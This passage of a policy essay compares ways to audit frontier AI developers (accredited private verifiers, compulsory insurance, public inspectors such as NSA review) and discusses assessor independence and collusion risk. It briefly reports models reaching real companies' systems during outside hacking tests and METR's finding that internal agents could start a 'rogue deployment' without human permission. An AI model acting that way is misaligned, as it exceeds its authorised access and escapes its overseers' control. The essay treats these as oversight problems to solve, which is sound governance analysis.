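Employees' fear of speaking can weaken an audit whatever the company's motive. Balesni says former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. In the earlier example, where a regulator back-checked one audit in five and insiders exposed one false certificate in twenty, silencing the insiders would reduce the largest benefit Brook would refuse from about $3.8m to $2.8m. Frontier AI has no routine back-checks, so its audits depend on insiders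 more than those in the example. A written list of what employees may tell an assessor, agreed before the work starts, would protect employees and the company's secrets better than deciding afterwards what they were allowed to say.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on AI safety. According to the National Law Review, the accord has four layers: a company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the response.

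The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, which methods to use or whether anyone must publish the results. No government body selects or approves the auditors. A developer could therefore satisfy the accord's wording with a lenient firm, a narrow task and a secret report. The requirement to involve a board committee is more useful because auditors can then approach someone above the managers whose work they criticise.

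OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this may be true and praises the choice of assessors. But he notes that OpenAI's announcement omits Altman's much stronger September pledge, and he fears the company is retreating from it. Korbak makes the same charge.

### A tester that nobody supervised

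Models from four developers reached real companies' systems during Irregular's hacking tests, and the responses suggest there is no agreed way to handle an outside tester's own mistakes. Irregular blamed one underlying issue, Anthropic reported incidents in different scenarios, and Google saw no need for public disclosure.

Nothing in these accounts suggests collusion. But no accrediting body had the power to demand Irregular's configurations, count the incidents, check its other clients' tests or suspend its work until it had fixed the fault. The public had to rely on the tester and its clients for information, and all of them had reputations to protect. Reporters and critics could point out missing details but could not obtain them.

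### Is there any proven collusion?

As of early December 2026, no publicly known court ruling, regulatory decision or independent investigation has established that an auditor colluded with a frontier AI developer. The evidence described here shows only that assessors depend on developers. OpenAI can refuse Transluce access, and Anthropic pays Faculty, but neither fact shows that an assessor has softened a finding in return for a benefit. Proving that would require something like the emails from the Brumadinho case, or an original test result that contradicted the published one.

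Some assessors have published findings that developers probably did not welcome. METR concluded in its report on the four companies that their internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR's November report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research also prompted public concern, according to NPR. These reports suggest that assessors who depend on developers do not always stay silent, but readers cannot tell from them whether assessors left out other findings.

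No case of collusion has been proven, but that is weak evidence of honesty while nobody routinely inspects assessors' files. If each act of collusion had a one in fifty chance of being discovered, ten acts would all stay hidden about 82 percent of the time. Developers have also had less reason to corrupt an assessor than Larkfield does in the earlier examples, because no US law yet makes the release of a frontier model depend on an outside auditor's approval. If legislators introduce such a requirement, the same assessors will face much larger temptations, and their record so far will be a poor guide to how they respond.

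## Should governments rely on accredited private auditors, insurers or public inspectors?

Two bills before Congress would assign different examiners to the most capable AI models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license private verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the IVO model, welcomed the bill in July as the start of a competitive market in verification. The American AI Security Act would instead send those models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Some legal researchers prefer requiring developers to buy liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect those developers. An auditor, an insurer and a public inspector might all find the same fault in Larkfield's model, but each would face different losses for missing it.

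### The case for accredited private auditors

In June 2026, Gillian Hadfield argued that the United States should license private verifiers rather than relying on more funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, because "the tests don't exist yet" (*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Testers can learn a great deal by attacking a model, but nobody can say how much testing is enough to call it safe. The strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that depend on whatever access they can negotiate. Hadfield expects licensing to turn this work into an industry that attracts investment and talent. The Foundation for American Innovation expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff from government safety institutes to set up verification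 firms.

Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* follows the regulatory-markets proposal in having a government set outcomes and license private bodies to check whether developers meet them. These independent verification organizations (IVOs) write the technical criteria and can revise them as the technology changes, without waiting for a legislature. Verification is voluntary, though the original proposal made it compulsory. Verified developers receive a seal of approval and perhaps some legal protection.

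Under this scheme, the state still decides how much risk to accept in return for innovation. Hadfield and Freedman argue that this is a question of values, which companies should not settle for everyone else. They add that a country with no testing institute could accept verification by an IVO licensed in a country it trusts. This would help most countries, though developers might then look for the one with the most lenient licensing office.

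Fathom no longer wants all verification to be voluntary. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI. Fathom also concedes that a competitive marketplace fits voluntary verification more naturally than compulsory verification.

Scholl explains that competition could do harm because an IVO that checks more than the government's minimum will take longer and charge more, so Larkfield can hire a quicker and cheaper rival. The penalties for poor work would come too late to change this. In the original regulatory-markets proposal, private regulators could penalise a client without losing it, but Scholl notes that Fathom left this power out. If Brook can only grant or refuse a certificate, its only serious sanction is refusal, which also ends its income from the client. Assigning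 IVOs at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but Scholl thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests.

This last point is too strong, because IVOs could compete for the regulator's approval instead of the developer's. Suppose three IVOs share a yearly rent of $6m, and the regulator gives more assignments to those that do well in back-checks. An IVO whose share of the work rose from a third to a half would gain $1m a year, and developers would have no influence over who got the assignments.

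But the regulator would have to recognise good work, and Hadfield's own argument casts doubt on whether it could. If nobody knows what a sufficient test looks like, the Commerce Department doesn't know which applicants deserve a licence. Her argument is a good reason to pay several teams to invent tests, which research grants could do, but a weaker reason to let those teams issue certificates before the tests exist. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work proves inadequate in practice, but experience may reveal nothing about a verifier's work on biological weapons for decades.

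Another argument for private verifiers is political. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, Freedman, who runs Fathom, starts from a 2026 Supreme Court ruling that the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Freedman concludes that the United States should protect the facts from politics instead of trying to protect regulators. Private testers would measure what models can do, and elected officials would decide what to do about it. If Congress, the states and the public could all see the findings, no single office could suppress them.

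Scholl replies that the evidence for vaccines' safety has not protected them from politics. Licensing also exposes verifiers to political pressure. CAISI, which would receive the IVOs' reports under Freedman's plan, answers to the Commerce Secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Brook would know that it might lose its accreditation over an unwelcome finding. Still, an administration would find it harder to silence five verifiers than one agency, provided the verifiers are allowed to publish.

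### Would an insurer be stricter?

The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically select and pay the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that certify them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would risk their own money on their assessments.

Suppose Larkfield has to buy a policy that pays up to $500m. Its chance of causing a claim that large is 0.1 percent a year with good safeguards and 1 percent with poor ones, so expected claims are $0.5m or $5m a year respectively. An insurer that mistakes poor safeguards for good ones loses an average of $4.5m a year, even if no regulator notices the mistake. The insurer therefore has a reason to inspect the safeguards closely, and to charge more or demand repairs if they are poor.

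Collusion also makes less sense for an insurer than for an auditor. Larkfield would have to offer the insurer more than $4.5m a year to ignore the poor safeguards, which would amount to paying the higher premium. Larkfield could still bribe an individual underwriter, but the insurer would have a financial reason to catch them.

Insurers may pay for precautions that their customers neglect, according to a LawAI post by someone who works for an AI insurance start-up. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it. Its owner has little reason to consider that benefit, but a company that insures most of the street does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers might fund safety research that none of them would fund alone.

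The argument for relying on insurers weakens when losses exceed the policy limit. If Larkfield's model contributed to a disaster that cost $100bn, the insurer would pay only its $500m limit, or 0.5%. Larkfield would go bankrupt long before it covered the rest. The insurer would have no more financial reason to prevent this disaster than a $500m accident, and it would probably concentrate on smaller, more common claims.

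Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure the largest losses. Developers would pay a compulsory fee for each training run above a certain size, and the money could support safety research and better estimates of the risk. Trout recommends basing the fee on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Effective compute would be easier to measure than safety, but careful and careless developers would pay the same fee for the same amount of it.

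Regulators could also require developers to issue catastrophe bonds, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them regular interest. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose their money and it would go towards the damage. Nobody now trades the risk that Larkfield's safeguards will fail, so the bonds would also give regulators new evidence. If investors suddenly demanded much higher interest from Larkfield than from its rivals, the regulator would have a reason to investigate. However, investors might know little about Larkfield beyond what they read in Brook's certificate.

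Insurers also lack the claims records they use to price other risks. By the rule of three, five developers would have to go 60 years without a catastrophe to show that each has less than a 1 percent chance of one per year. Even ordinary AI risks are proving hard to insure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the industry saw the technology as too much of a "black box". If no insurer would cover Larkfield, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban unless the government provided the cover itself.

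CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the controls those customers describe exist. Cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature, had a similar problem and never developed a way to verify customers' security well enough to discipline them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that insurers need trusted outside verification before they can cover catastrophic AI risk.

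Compulsory insurance would probably also need auditors, but it could change whom they work for. If an insurer hired Brook, a lenient report would cost Brook's client money, which is an advantage over an audit that Larkfield buys for itself. The advantage would be smaller if insurers competed so hard for a few large developers that they accepted superficial audits to win the premiums.

Harm that nobody can trace is the hardest case for insurance, because an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that, under current US law, victims generally have to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. This could be difficult if, for example, someone who built a weapon might have used three companies' models and a textbook. If victims could prove Larkfield's responsibility in only one case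 in ten, poor safeguards would add $0.45m a year to the insurer's expected claims instead of $4.5m.

A legislature could make developers share liability for one another's catastrophic failures. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would encourage them to monitor one another and share safety technology. They might set up a mutual insurer, as many of the largest US law firms have done despite competing for clients. Victims might then not need to prove whose model had helped an attacker, but they would still need to prove that some AI model had, and all the developers would have an interest in denying it. If five developers shared liability equally, a careless one would also bear only a fifth of the cost of its own disaster.

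Insurance therefore works best for harm that is frequent enough to price, small enough to pay for and easy to trace, such as an AI agent that deletes a customer's records.

### The case for public inspectors

A public inspector doesn't need a fee from Larkfield and, with the right law, can inspect it without an invitation. Stein and colleagues make the most systematic case for giving public inspectors the audits where the risks are greatest. They compared nine audit regimes and found that public bodies generally did more of the work where the risks were grave, and also where a few companies dominated the market.

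From this comparison, the paper derives three steps for choosing an auditor. A government first asks how critical an audit is, then who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do it. It then picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, Stein and colleagues conclude that officials or publicly appointed experts should take part directly in tests that concern critical risks, use sensitive information and require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that need only a user's access. Direct government participation is practical because there are few frontier developers. A government might be able to inspect every frontier model, even though it could never inspect every type of radio.

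This reasoning starts from how governments divide the work now, which is its weakness. Stein and colleagues assume that an audit regime is effective largely because it suits its industry, but acknowledge that politics and history also shape these regimes. For example, public bodies may dominate nuclear security because they are better at it or were there first.

Representative Josh Gottheimer wants Congress to make government review compulsory. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) says that the voluntary scheme set up by a June 2026 executive order "lacks real teeth". MeriTalk reports that he believes outside testing organisations can help developers but do not have the capacity or security clearances to replace the government.

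His bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before releasing it or substantially changing it. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

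### Can a government do the work?

The agency needs enough staff to meet the deadline, because any model it failed to review in time would in effect be approved. Larkfield could also gain by answering the NSA's questions slowly. Congress could remove that incentive by pausing the deadline while the agency waits for information from a developer.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for AI auditing, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen of them. Gottheimer's bill covers four threats, so a review that needed a dozen people for each would occupy 48. If five developers each submitted a model every two months and each review took 30 days, two or three reviews would be under way at any time, occupying about 120 specialists. At $300,000 each, they would cost about $36m a year, excluding computing costs.

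Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts CAISI's whole budget at $15m and calls this too little to assess models systematically. The sum needed is small for a government, and the NSA has far greater resources than CAISI. Hiring may be harder than finding the money. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Private auditors need the same people and computing power, but they can pay more than the civil service.

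The events of 2026 suggest that political pressure is a more serious objection in the United States. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, and OpenAI reportedly came under White House pressure to restrict its next one. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026). In August, five senators asked the administration to explain its "opaque standards" (Gillibrand's office, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

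Dean Ball, a former White House staff member who favours private governance, gives a similar account in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He writes that officials dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of his appointment, and that the rest of its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. He says nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

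A government that controls the inspectors could pass a developer it favours or block one that has annoyed it. Developers could also capture the inspectors. Hatheway objects to a review process that AI executives help to design. A public inspector who hopes to work for Larkfield also has no accreditation rent to lose. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency, which would make the rules clearer and harder to change. The president could still dismiss the agency's head, so it would not be fully protected from political pressure.

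### Dividing the work

Several proposals combine public and private examiners, but they disagree about who should examine the most serious risks. Amuse on X, a conservative newsletter, describes two levels of outside review in the FRONTIER Act. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. Developers with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO, which would judge whether their frameworks were good enough. The bill would therefore give private verifiers much of the work that Stein and colleagues would give to public bodies.

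According to the Cato Institute, an earlier draft of the bill paired private checks with CAISI's own evaluations of models. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* proposes a government licence for every frontier model, based on audits by approved private firms. Those audits would count as approved after a set time, so the government could license a model based on a private firm's findings without testing the model itself.

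Lawfare describes growing support for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Google has proposed a version for AI. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so it doesn't depend on any one firm it disciplines. A body for frontier AI might have only five important members and would struggle if it lost one.

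A simpler division would assign each question to the examiner best placed to answer it. Public testers would spend their 30 days testing whether Larkfield's model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Brook would audit the company's controls, such as who can copy the model's weights and whether staff report incidents. An insurer would cover ordinary harm up to a limit and see Brook's report. The public testers could also repeat some of Brook's work as a back-check.

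When several examiners divide the work, they may leave something important unchecked. Suppose Larkfield relies on its staff to spot suspicious users and stop them from getting help with a weapon. The public testers might leave this safeguard to Brook because it is a company control, while Brook might assume that the biological testing covers it. One body would need to list every safety claim Larkfield makes and assign each to an examiner.

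*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register that could help with this. Unlike California's register of auditors, it would list frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of, and would face penalties for fraud or incomplete answers. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could quickly halt its use by suspending the registration. Officials could also compare Larkfield's disclosures with Brook's report and ask why Brook had left out a known risk.

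Someone must also have the power to act on a bad result. Fathom compares three proposals from mid-2026. The federal draft would have let attorneys general ask a court to stop a release. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a release. OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role and let developers hire their own auditors. If developers could ignore the results under an advisory system, government testing for the gravest risks would achieve little.

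The table lists the facts that should make a government more or less willing to choose each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Facts in its favour | Facts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited private auditors | Experts agree on the tests; there are many developers; back-checks expose poor work | Developers choose among a few auditors; failures are rare |
| Compulsory insurance | Claims are frequent, traceable and below the policy limit | Losses could bankrupt the developer; nobody can prove the cause |
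| Public inspectors | There are few developers; the evidence is secret; the agency can hire and keep experts | Politicians interfere; the agency cannot meet its deadlines |
| Public tests of grave risks, private audits of controls | Dangerous abilities need secret tests, but company controls do not | Responsibilities are unclear; the same few experts move between both sides |

At the end of 2026, frontier AI has few developers and no settled tests for its gravest risks, and much of the evidence about those risks is too sensitive to share widely. These facts favour public testing for cyber and biological dangers, combined with private audits of company controls. The case for public testing is stronger in a country whose testing institute can keep its experts through a change of government than in one where a new director lasts only a few days. The case for private auditors would strengthen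 if separate teams testing the same model began to reach the same conclusions, because a regulator could then spot a lenient auditor without building a large testing service.
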